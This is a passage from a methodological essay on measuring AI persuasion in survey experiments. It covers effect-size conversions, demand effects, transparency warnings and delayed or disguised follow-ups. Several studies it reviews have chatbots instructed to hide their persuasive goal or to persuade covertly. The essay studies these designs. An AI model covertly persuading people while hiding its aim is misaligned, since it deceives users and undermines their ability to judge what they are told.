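| Standard deviations | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.49 |
| Points on the same scale stretched to 0–100 | 12 |
| Percentage points of people on the AI's side | 21 |

The first three figures are the same result divided by different constants, though the third assumes that the labels are equally far apart, so that going from "somewhat" to "strongly" is as big a change as going from "neither" to "somewhat". The fourth is a different kind of quantity, because it depends on where the researchers put the cut-off between the two sides and how many people's answers were close to it.

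For a small shift of $\tau$ points, the change in the share of people above a cut-off $c$ is approximately

$$\Delta P\approx f(c)\times\tau$$

where $f(c)$ is the share of people per scale point around the cut-off. If answers followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations could carry at most 14% of people across any one line, and that would happen only if the line ran through the middle of the crowd. With a cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above the starting average, the same shift would carry 6% across.

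So 21 percentage points is more than a bell curve would produce. Part of the reason may be that this figure comes from only one of the three questions, the one about a payment of $1,500 a month. The coding probably matters too. Velez and colleagues treated the answers as votes in an imaginary referendum and counted neutral answers as votes against, a rule they hadn't specified in advance. A supporter who moved from "somewhat support" to neutral therefore counted as a lost vote, while an opponent had to move past neutral to count as a gained one. About 60% of participants started as supporters, so most people needed only a short move to change their vote. Supporters also moved further than opponents, by 0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22.

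In the same study, a smaller effect was no longer statistically significant once the cut-off was applied. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the three-question index by 0.034 standard deviations, which was statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test. As a share of votes, the effect was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7.

Chen and colleagues analysed the same answers with a cut-off and on the full five-point scale, so readers can see how a cut-off affects comparisons. Their main results give the share of people who chose any answer on the AI's side, with neutral counted as not on its side. The appendix gives the effects on the full scale.

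| AI and position | Five-point scale | Stretched to 0–100 | Percentage points of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, for in-state tuition | 0.57 | 14 | 20.3 |
| Four models, against a higher minimum wage | 0.52 | 13 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a higher minimum wage | 0.41 | 10 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, against a higher minimum wage | 0.70 | 18 | 16.2 |

In the first experiment (top two rows), the effect on tuition was 10% larger than the effect on the minimum wage when measured in points, and 49% larger when measured in people. The likely reason is that participants started with different levels of support, averaging 4.15 for a higher minimum wage and 2.83 for tuition on the opening questions. Many people were probably close to the cut-off on tuition, whereas a typical supporter of a higher minimum wage could become much less enthusiastic without ending up opposed.

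In the second experiment (bottom two rows), Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved supporters of a higher minimum wage clearly further than it moved opponents. When the effect is measured in people, it is larger for opponents, but the difference is within the margin of error.

The choice of measure can also change how models rank. On the minimum wage in the first experiment, GPT-4.1 had a larger effect than Grok 4 in points (0.52 versus 0.46) but a smaller one in percentage points (11.7 versus 12.7). Both gaps are small enough to be chance, so neither measure gives good grounds for ranking the two models.

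The cut-off also makes two of the main studies appear to disagree more than they do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, while Chen and colleagues tried the same instruction and found no overall advantage. By Chen and colleagues' main measure, the instruction helped on the minimum wage and hurt on tuition in both experiments. On the full scale, it helped on both issues in both experiments, by an average of 0.04 points, or about 0.9 on a 0–100 scale. That is still well below the 2.3 points in the Hackenburg study, and the instruction clearly made OpenAI's models less persuasive on either measure.

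Reducing five answers to two also wastes information. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the AI effect for tuition was 29 times its standard error on the full scale and 22 times for the share in favour. For the minimum wage, the figures were 28 and 19. Using the share in favour therefore reduced precision about as much as losing 40% of the participants on tuition and 55% on the minimum wage.

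A referendum depends on the share of people who support each side, and most readers find a share easier to understand than a fraction of a standard deviation. Confusingly, Hackenburg and colleagues use "percentage points" for points on their 0–100 scale. Chen and colleagues instead describe changes in the share of people as "scale points", so their 0.203 scale points means 20.3 percentage points.

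A reader who takes these labels at face value could easily misjudge the evidence. On a common 0–100 scale, the most persuasive off-the-shelf model in the Hackenburg study had an effect of 11.8, and the open conversation about basic income had an effect of 12. The same effects are labeled 11.8 "percentage points" and 21 percentage points, so the second sounds almost twice as large.

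## When participants answer as they think the researchers want

Someone who hears an AI argue for net zero and then raises their answer from 65 to 74 may have changed their mind, or they may have guessed that the researchers wanted a higher number and given one. Both produce the same change on the answer scale. Researchers call the second a demand effect, meaning a change in answers caused by what participants believe the researchers want or expect.

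Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, trace the concern to the psychologist Martin Orne, who argued in 1962 that participants try to be "good subjects" by looking for clues to the hypothesis in the recruitment material, the experiment and the researchers' behaviour, and then trying to confirm it. Economists worry about this too. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) cites a 2010 paper by Daniel Zizzo on two sources of these demand effects. Participants may feel social pressure from the experimenter, or they may infer from the experiment's design how they ought to behave. An online survey removes most of the social pressure, since no experimenter is in the room, but participants can still make inferences from the design.

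A demand effect depends on what participants think the researchers want, which distinguishes it from social desirability bias. Someone who hides a hostile view of immigrants to look decent would hide it whatever the researchers' hypothesis was.

### How a guess becomes a changed answer

A demand effect occurs only if participants guess what the researchers want, care enough to act on the guess, and adjust their answers. Not everyone who guesses will want to help. Mummolo and Peterson describe earlier work on "negativistic" participants, who do the opposite of what they think the researchers want, and on others who don't care either way.

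Let $g$ be the share of people who guess that the researchers hope for higher answers, $h$ the share of guessers who help, $r$ the share of guessers who resist, and $s$ the number of points by which each of them adjusts. The average distortion is then

$$D=g\,(h-r)\,s$$

Suppose 80% of participants guess that the researchers want higher answers. If 30% of those participants raise their answers by 10 points to help and 10% lower theirs by 10 points to resist, the average answer across all participants rises by 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 1.6 points. If equal numbers help and resist, the average doesn't change.

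A distortion that was equal in the treatment and control groups would cancel out. de Quidt and colleagues write the measured effect as

$$\text{measured effect}=\tau+D_T-D_C$$

where $\tau$ is the true effect and $D_T$ and $D_C$ are the distortions in the treatment and control groups. Random assignment doesn't make $D_T$ and $D_C$ equal, because the treatment itself can supply the clue.

Most survey experiments give participants little indication of what the researchers expect. For example, a participant reads one version of a news article without knowing that other people are reading a different one. When Mummolo and Peterson asked people to pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven, 33% of those who had been told nothing about it chose correctly, compared with the 14% to 17% expected from random guessing.

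An AI persuasion experiment makes it much easier to guess what the researchers want. Someone who answers the same questions before and after a chatbot argues for net zero can tell which answer would count as a success for the chatbot, without having to imagine what other groups are doing. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models not to reveal the goal of persuading, but participants could still infer a good deal from seven turns of one-sided argument.

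People in the control group also answer twice, with a chat about dogs in between. They may wonder whether the study is about mood, memory or AI in general, but nothing in the chat suggests that their support for net zero should go up or down. $D_C$ is therefore probably close to zero, which leaves $D_T$ in the estimate. A neutral chat about net zero would draw both groups' attention to the policy, but it wouldn't suggest to the control group which way their support should move either.

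A participant who recognises which position the chatbot is arguing for still has to guess what the researchers want. They might think the researchers hope to show how persuasive AI is, or that they are testing whether people can see through it. The first guess pushes answers towards the chatbot's position, and the second pushes them away from it.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson tested for demand effects by telling participants the purpose of experiments. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, and the hypothesis was that they would prefer outlets friendly to their own party. In another, people said whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the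 country was a democracy, which was expected to make them less willing to support an attack.

Before each experiment, the researchers randomly varied how much they told people about its purpose. In the first survey, some people read a hint and others read a plain statement of the hypothesis. In the second, the researchers gave different people opposite predictions, each with a plausible reason. For instance, some read that people would choose friendly news outlets because they like to have their views confirmed, while others read that people would choose critical outlets because they want to be open-minded. In the remaining three surveys, the researchers also offered some people 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis.

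The researchers then compared each experiment's effect among people who knew its purpose with its effect among people who had been told nothing. When no payment was offered, they found no sign that knowing the hypothesis made people confirm it. In the first news experiment, people who knew the hypothesis were, if anything, less likely to behave as predicted, but the second experiment did not repeat this result.

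On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs, the offer of 25 cents increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 points out of 100, and the effect in an experiment on welfare by 5 points, though the welfare result was borderline. Among people recruited through the survey company Qualtrics, even the payment made no detectable difference.

These results don't rule out that some people had guessed the hypothesis without help and were already acting on it. To check, Mummolo and Peterson took people who had been in more than one experiment and compared those who had guessed the first experiment's hypothesis with those who hadn't. In the next experiment, the effect was 6 points larger among the correct guessers, with a standard error of 4, so the difference could easily be chance. Even if it were real and due entirely to demand, it would raise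 the average effect by only two or three points, because correct guessers made up 38% of the sample.

Another objection is that many participants weren't paying attention. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, attributes this explanation of the null results to a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson's figures give it some support. Their plain statements raised the share of people who could later identify the hypothesis by only 14 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in another. If the statement informed only 19 people in 100, an average difference of 2 points across the sample would mean a difference of about 10 points among those 19. This calculation is rough, because some people may have understood the statement but forgotten it by the time the researchers asked.

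In an AI persuasion experiment, inattention is less likely to keep participants from guessing what the researchers want. People can skim a sentence about the purpose of a survey, but they can't easily reply to a chatbot for several turns without noticing what it is arguing for.

### Bounding the distortion by adding to it

de Quidt and colleagues approached the problem by creating demand effects on purpose. If researchers push answers up in one group and down in another, and each push is stronger than any hint in the original design, then the answer people would have given without any hint must lie somewhere in between.

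For a treatment effect, the method has four steps:

1. Randomly divide both the treatment group and the control group into two halves.
2. Tell one half of each group that the researchers expect higher answers than usual, and the other half that they expect lower ones.
3. For the smallest plausible effect, subtract the control group's pushed-up average from the treatment group's pushed-down average.
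4. For the largest plausible effect, subtract the control group's pushed-down average from the treatment group's pushed-up average.

With $a^+$ for an average answer after an upward push and $a^-$ for one after a downward push, the true effect lies between

$$a^-_T-a^+_C \quad\text{and}\quad a^+_T-a^-_C$$

The researchers demonstrated this with a dull task. People pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for no extra pay or for one cent per 100 points. Some also read that they would "do us a favor" by working harder than they normally would, or less hard. These are the average scores, converted from the published results:

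| | Asked to work less hard | No request | Asked to work harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra pay | 1,020 | 1,364 | 1,620 |
| One cent per 100 points | 1,796 | 1,904 | 1,968 |

When the researchers made no request, pay raised the score by 540 points. The lower bound on this effect is 1,796 − 1,620 = 176 points, and the upper bound is 1,968 − 1,020 = 948. Because the lower bound is above zero, pay would still have increased effort even if participants in the two groups had been trying very hard to please the researchers in opposite directions.

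De Quidt and colleagues call the "favor" wording a strong push. In their weak version, they only stated an expectation, such as "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will work harder". This statement is honest because "these instructions" include the push itself, which the researchers did expect people to follow. With the weak wording, the bounds on the effect of pay narrowed to 530 and 588 points.

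The seven online experiments had about 19,000 participants in total and covered 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing a dollar with a stranger or investing in a risky project. With the weak wording, the gap between pushed-up and pushed-down answers averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The largest gap was 0.29, and in most tasks the gap wasn't statistically significant. With the strong wording, the gap averaged about 0.6 standard deviations and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06.

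No AI persuasion experiment appears to have used this method, but these figures give a rough idea of what one might find. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations is about 4 points. The distance between the bounds on a treatment effect is the sum of the gaps in the treatment and control groups, here about 8 points. If the bounds were symmetrical around the measured effect, an effect of 12 points would have bounds of 8 and 16. With the strong wording, the bounds would be −6 and 30, too far apart to be useful.

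### Whether a weak push is strong enough

Which wording is appropriate depends on how clear the purpose already is. de Quidt and colleagues model this as a problem of weighing two clues. Let $p_L$ be the strength of the clue in the experiment itself and $p_T$ the strength of the researchers' statement, each from 0 (no information) to 1 (certainty). If the conversation suggests that the researchers want higher answers and the statement says they expect lower ones, the participant's overall belief is

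$$B=\frac{p_L-p_T}{1-p_L\,p_T}$$

where +1 means certainty that the researchers want higher answers, and −1 certainty that they want lower ones.

Suppose nine minutes with a persuasive chatbot is a clue of strength 0.6, and a sentence about expecting lower answers is a clue of strength 0.4. Then $B$ is 0.26, so participants still believe on balance that the researchers want higher answers. The answers that the sentence was meant to push down are still too high, and the intended lower bound on the effect may be too high as well. With a statement of strength 0.8, $B$ is −0.38 and the method works. de Quidt and colleagues consider weak wording sufficient for most studies, because participants usually learn more from an explicit statement than from the design. That is less certain when the treatment is an open attempt to persuade.

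The method also fails if too many people do the opposite of what the researchers ask. In a further experiment, people did a task once without a push and again with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and only 5% went the other way. The gaps between the two rounds were about as large as when different people did the task under each condition. de Quidt and colleagues therefore suggest a cheap version of the method, in which researchers repeat a question with a push at the end of the study. In an AI experiment, this would usually be the third time people answered the question, and anchoring on their earlier answers could make the gap look too small.

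Testing different people avoids this and doesn't require an enormous sample. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.8 between before and after the conversation, about 1,130 people who had all talked to the same persuasive AI would give 80% power to detect a 3-point gap between upward and downward pushes.

### Why the two papers leave different impressions

Mummolo and Peterson conclude that worries about demand effects in survey experiments may be largely exaggerated. de Quidt and colleagues also think that typical demand effects are modest, but show that people can respond substantially to a strong signal of what the researchers want. The two teams measured different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

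Mummolo and Peterson measured whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between two groups. To help confirm the hypothesis, participants had to work out which group they were in. Someone who reads that people prefer news from friendly outlets can act on that directly. But someone who reads that people are less willing to attack democracies, and then reads about a country that isn't one, has to realise that they should sound more willing to attack. de Quidt and colleagues told participants which way to shift their answers. Their 0.13 standard deviations is the full distance between answers pushed up and answers pushed down, so the typical shift in either direction is about half as large. Mummolo and Peterson could easily have missed a distortion of that size.

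On this point, AI persuasion experiments are closer to de Quidt and colleagues' design, since participants can tell from the chatbot's arguments which way to shift their answers. But the chatbot doesn't ask them to do so as a favour to the researchers.

Later tests have mostly been reassuring. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes three experiments with 2,254 people in which explicit cues had no detectable effect. One of the tasks was a money-sharing game in which weak pushes had changed behavior in de Quidt and colleagues' study. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

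*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports a harsher test, in which the researchers deliberately tried to manipulate their own results. In a laboratory and on two online platforms, they used strong wording to push treatment and control groups in opposite directions. They couldn't eliminate or reverse any of the expected effects, but when the true difference was zero, this wording created false positives in the larger online samples.

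For AI persuasion, this suggests that demand is unlikely to explain an effect of 12 points, but could explain a difference of 1 or 2 points between conditions if the purpose is more obvious in one of them. For example, a model that argues bluntly might make the purpose more obvious than one that tells stories.

### Making the persuasion obvious

If participants were mostly giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, making the study's purpose clearer should increase the measured effect. In four experiments from 2026, researchers told people something unflattering about the AI before the conversation, and the measured effect fell.

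In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies from the Hackenburg experiments. The introduction described the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw only this introduction, and a second also saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

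In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, some of these participants also learned which side the AI would take.

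DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that AI systems in general can be biased. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and some of these also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to persuade participants of the view most economists hold.

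| What people learned before the conversation | Experiment | Reduction in measured attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| The content is AI-generated | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected |
| The AI's goal and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half (12.6 points to 6.3) |
| AI can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 46% |
| The same, plus which side it would take | Orchinik and Rand | No significant further reduction |
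| AI systems can be biased in general | DiGiuseppe and Robison | None detected |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% |
| The same, plus details about Altman | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% |

The percentages compare changes from the first answer to the second, since none of the experiments had a group without a persuasive conversation. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's, the AI generally argued against people's starting views, so part of each change was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't reduce. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 on a 0–4 scale without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest one, a difference of 28%. If regression to the mean accounted for 0.30 of each fall, persuasion accounted for 0.90 without a warning and 0.56 with the strongest one,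 so the warning reduced persuasion by 38%.

### Two readings of the warnings

The results count against the simplest demand explanation, that people see what the AI is arguing for and give the researchers the matching answer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants who could read the exact stance the AI was arguing for moved about half as far as the others, and the estimated difference was negative for all 60 policies. Those who knew the AI's instructions also scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them. So the others hadn't all fully recognised the attempt, even though they knew that a campaign was behind the chat. Participants may guess the purpose less automatically than the design of these experiments suggests.

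Orchinik and Rand's comparison between the two warnings is in principle more direct, because participants who wanted to comply but didn't know which way to move could learn the direction from the more specific warning. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, so there was no sign of compliance. But each estimate had a margin of error of more than 3 points, so these results can't rule out a small effect.

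Alternatively, the warnings may have introduced demand effects of their own, in which case the smaller effect is the distorted one. Telling participants that an AI may manipulate them could easily suggest that the researchers want them to resist. Those who keep their second answer close to their first may then be trying to please the researchers, or to avoid looking gullible, even if the arguments changed their minds.

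Genuine resistance can also hide compliance. Suppose knowing the AI's goal makes people more sceptical, which lowers the effect by 9 points, and also makes some of them more obliging, which raises it by 3. Researchers would see a fall of 6 points and might conclude that nobody was complying. The experiments also don't show why an effect of 6.3 points remained among people who had read the AI's instructions. Those people may have found the arguments good, or they may have been polite.

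Some details suggest real resistance rather than a last-minute adjustment of the answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare the transcripts in pairs and judge which participant argued more. People who had read the strongest allegation of bias wrote more and argued back more before the final question appeared. People who knew the AI's goal in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also reported more counterarguing, but they did so after giving their final answer and may have been justifying that answer.

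The AI-generated label and the general note about bias did not reduce the measured effect. If any official-looking caution made people keep their answers unchanged to please the researchers, both notices should have reduced it. Nearly 98% of the people who saw the label remembered it, so they hadn't overlooked it. But neither notice mentioned an attempt to persuade, so people had less reason to think the researchers were testing their resistance.

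The bias experiment is the least useful of the four for detecting demand effects. An allegation that ChatGPT favours the other party gives people a reason to distrust its arguments, and that distrust should reduce real persuasion whether or not participants are trying to please the researchers.

To separate the two readings, researchers could vary what participants believe about the study while keeping what they know about the AI the same. Everyone would read the AI's instructions. Half would then read that the researchers expect people to move towards the AI's position, and half that the researchers expect people to stay where they are. Since both halves would know the same things about the AI, any difference between them would come from wanting to help or defy the researchers.

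### Hiding the purpose

Researchers can also try to keep participants from guessing the purpose of the study. Mummolo and Peterson describe several ways to do this from political science, such as placing the treatment in a letter to the editor or telling people that a study of racial attitudes is about "people and places in the news". In an AI experiment, researchers could mix the question they care about with others, as Frantzi and colleagues did, or give the conversation another apparent purpose.

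Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, disguised the persuasion as ordinary conversation. In a laboratory in Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they spoke to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view of the situation if the participant had rated it above 5, and for a stricter view if they had rated it below 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

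When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. After neutral conversations, ratings stayed at about 5.5. To limit demand effects, the researchers also excluded psychology students, who might have expectations about the design, and used an experimenter who couldn't understand Chinese, the language participants spoke to the chatbot.

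But it isn't clear that the purpose stayed hidden. Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that they hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them. Someone can notice such an attempt and still like the chatbot, though, and 53 people are too few to show that two sets of ratings are equal. Asking participants at the end what they thought the study was for would have been a better test.

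Participants also had plenty of clues to what the researchers wanted. They answered the same question immediately before and after every conversation. They went through both kinds of conversation four times, so they could notice that the chatbot sometimes challenged their rating and sometimes talked about pets. Mummolo and Peterson quote Zizzo's warning that people can learn what researchers are after from a sequence of tasks like this.

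Regression to the mean is another difficulty. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and noisy answers tend to drift in the same directions. The stable average after neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because it combined high and low ratings whose drifts could cancel. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

In the basic income study by Velez and colleagues, the purpose of the covert persuasion was much better hidden than that of the single open conversation, and its effect was less than a tenth as large. But the covert version was also a much weaker treatment, with arguments scattered among other things that people had come to talk about, so the gap may not be due to demand.

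A study's purpose is hardest to hide when the persuasive conversation is long and the question about it comes straight afterwards. A chatbot can't argue well for a policy without mentioning it, so participants who then rate that policy can connect the two. Researchers are more likely to hide the connection if they ask the question later, in a survey that appears to be about something else, or if they record what people do instead of asking what they think.

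## Delayed surveys, disguised surveys and behaviour as checks

Most AI persuasion experiments measure attitudes moments after the conversation, when participants still remember their first answer and know what the chatbot was arguing for. To check whether a change in attitude is real, researchers can ask the same people again weeks later, disguise the later survey as an unrelated study, or record behaviour instead of stated attitudes. None of these checks is conclusive, because a change that isn't real can pass some of them and a real one can fail.

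### Asking again a month later

If a conversation really changed people's attitudes, the persuaded group should still differ from the control group weeks later. The difference will probably be smaller by then, because people forget arguments and hear opposing ones. If participants only gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the difference should disappear.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from their first experiment again after one month. The immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o had shrunk to 36% of its original size on the first ten policies and 42% on the much wider set. The conversations had initially raised agreement by about 9 points, so 36% is a little over 3 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, *Nature*'s commentary on Lin and colleagues' election experiments, similarly reports that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

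So part of the effect outlasts the session, but the percentage doesn't show how much of the original effect was real. Let $d$ be the share of the first effect that came from demand. Let $s$ be the share of the real attitude change that survives until the follow-up. If the demand effect has worn off completely by then, the share of the first effect that remains is

$$p=s(1-d)$$

Hackenburg and colleagues measured $p$, but many combinations of $s$ and $d$ produce the same value:

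| Share of the first effect due to demand | Real change that survived, if 36% of the effect remains | Real change that survived, if 42% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 42% |
| 20% | 45% | 53% |
| 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 58% | 86% | 100% |

In the top row, the whole measured effect was real attitude change, but people have since lost most of it. In the bottom row, more than half of the measured effect was never real, and people have kept nearly all of the rest. Researchers therefore can't tell from fading alone whether people forgot or a demand effect wore off.

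In the formula, $s$ can't exceed 1 unless attitudes keep moving in the AI's direction after the conversation, so demand can account for at most 58% to 64% of the first effect. This limit assumes that demand no longer affects answers at the follow-up. But people who recognise the study may again give the answers they think the researchers want, especially if they remember the debrief.

Memory of an earlier answer can also make an effect appear to persist. Suppose the AI changed nobody's attitude, but people in the persuasion group answered 9 points higher after the chat because they wanted to be helpful. A month later, someone who remembers answering 74 may start from that number. If this anchor has a weight of $v$ in the later answer, the two groups will still differ by $9v$ points.

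For memory alone to preserve 36% of the effect, $v$ would have to be 0.36, which seems high for a number that people gave once, a month earlier. But they may only need to recall that they came out in favour, and the procedure made that easier by showing them both scores and asking for a written reason for the change. Writing the reason may even have convinced some of them. Their attitude a month later would then be real, but the questionnaire would have helped to create it.

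Forgetting the first answer has the opposite effect. If people kept their second answer close to the first to seem consistent, they may feel freer to report a change once they no longer remember the first. The measured effect would then grow over time, or fade more slowly than the actual change in attitude. In Teng and colleagues' Hong Kong experiment, average ratings had moved slightly further after two weeks, which fits this account, although the sample was small.

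A next-day follow-up would narrow down the possibilities. A demand effect that depends on the session should mostly have gone by then, while people should still remember many of the arguments. But forgetting is usually fastest at the start, so even a sharp overnight drop could come from either forgetting or a fading demand effect.

### Disguising the later survey

An obfuscated follow-up addresses demand effects more directly, because participants don't know that the later survey is connected to the experiment. They therefore have no reason to please the researchers or to look consistent to them. Any real attitude change should still be measurable, except for the part that has faded.

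*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an experiment with 811 Americans in December 2024. Participants chose one of seven positions on US support for Ukraine, from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). Walter excluded everyone who chose the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level. The rest had a six-minute conversation with GPT-4o, wrote about their favourite holiday to distract them, and then answered the question again. In the persuasion group, GPT-4o argued for the middle option, whichever side the participant had started on.

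The outcome was the change in distance from the middle. The persuasive chatbot reduced this distance by 0.39 points (about 0.42 standard deviations) more than the control chatbot did, with a standard error of 0.07.

Walter later invited the same people to a second survey on Prolific, under a different researcher name. It had a new header, layout and colour scheme, and extra questions on other subjects, but the Ukraine question was the same as before. People answered an average of 29 days after the experiment, and 70.1% of the original sample took part.

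The effect was still statistically significant, though Walter shows its size only in a chart. If answers varied as much as in the main study, the standard error with about 570 people would be about 0.08. To be significant, the estimate then had to be at least roughly 0.16 points, or about 41% of the first effect. The true effect could be smaller, since an estimate that passes a significance test is more likely to be too high than too low.

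This is better evidence against demand effects than an ordinary follow-up provides. It also reduces the problem of selective dropout, because people who disliked the chatbot have less reason to avoid a survey that looks unrelated to it. Walter also recalculated the initial effect using only the people who later returned, and it was nearly identical to the effect in the full sample, so those who returned had not been unusually easy to persuade.

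Disguising the survey doesn't remove the influence of memory. Participants saw the same question with the same seven options, and anyone who recognised it could have repeated their last answer or realised who was asking. The chatbot had also openly recommended one of the options. After the conversation, 7.5 times as many people chose that option in the persuasion group as in the control group. A month later, some may have remembered it as the sensible answer without being able to say why, though such a lasting impression is arguably a form of persuasion.

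#### A control chatbot that took the participant's side

The control condition complicates both results. The control chatbot, which Walter calls neutral, was instructed to make participants feel validated, leave them more confident in the position they already held, supply supporting facts and avoid anything that might raise doubts. In an earlier draft, Walter described it more accurately as a chatbot that confirms people's existing views.

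The measured effect is therefore the difference between pulling people towards the middle and encouraging them to stay where they are. It would overstate the effect of persuasion alone if the encouragement worked. The answers immediately after the conversation give some idea of whether it did:

| Position after the conversation | Control chatbot | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the middle | 9.1% | 32.8% |
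| Same distance from the middle | 84.2% | 62.6% |
| Further from the middle | 6.7% | 4.6% |

The control group didn't become more extreme overall, since slightly more people moved inwards than outwards. Most of the difference between the groups comes from people whom the persuasive chatbot moved. But the control group might have moved further inwards without the encouragement. Walter excluded everyone who chose the middle option, so regression to the mean should bring some of the others back towards it. If a neutral chat would have reduced the average distance from the middle option by 0.1 points more than the control chat did, persuasion would account for 0.29 points of the 0.39-point difference between the groups.

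The seven-point scale would also miss some of the encouragement's effect. People who started at 1 or 7 couldn't become more extreme, but they could become more certain and so less likely to drift over the following month. A lasting difference between the groups could then arise partly because control participants held on to their views. Comparing both groups with people who had talked about an unrelated subject would separate the encouragement's effect from the treatment's.

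The encouragement may also have created a demand effect in the control group. A chatbot that praises someone's position suggests that they should keep it, while the persuasive chatbot suggests that they should change it. Both suggestions widen the gap between the groups immediately after the conversation, but they have less effect a month later because the survey is disguised.

Walter gives other reasons to doubt that demand explains the result. The first effect of 0.42 standard deviations is more than three times the 0.13 that de Quidt and colleagues found for weak hints about what researchers expect. But six minutes of explicit recommendation could be a stronger cue than a weak hint, and de Quidt and colleagues' strong wording shifted answers by more than 0.42. Walter also points out that participants could think it equally admirable to change their mind or to stand firm, which would make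 the direction of any demand effect unclear. That is plausible, but the disguised survey is better evidence because it doesn't depend on guessing what participants found admirable.

Researchers could measure the benefit of the disguise by randomly sending half the participants an open follow-up and the other half a disguised one. Forgetting should be the same in both halves, so any extra effect in the open survey would indicate how much participants were still responding to the study itself.

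### Signing a petition

If people have come to support a cause, more of them should be willing to do something for it. Acting also takes more effort or money than choosing a number on a scale, so fewer people should do it just to help the researchers.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign one of several real petitions, for example to change the voting system, protect trees or end the suffering of mother pigs. The control group talked to an AI about fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners. Afterwards, everyone reported their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it, and then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant had entered their name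 and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and submitted the form.

The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also led participants to give the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus payment and to make 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that earned the organisation money. The click result depended on a single petition about child poverty. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations.

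The signatures were real, and the organisations gained them whatever the signers' motives, but they may not confirm the change in reported attitudes. If both came from the same change of mind, the versions of the AI that shifted attitudes most should also have collected the most signatures. The first experiment tested 15 versions, combining five models with three sets of instructions, and the correlation between a version's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was 0.05. The second compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

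#### Few conditions and noisy estimates

A correlation based on 15 or eight points is very imprecise. Statisticians usually calculate its margin of error by converting the correlation $r$ to a quantity $z$ that has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of points:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

After converting the limits back, the 95% confidence interval is −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The first interval makes a very strong relationship unlikely, but both intervals are consistent with a moderate one.

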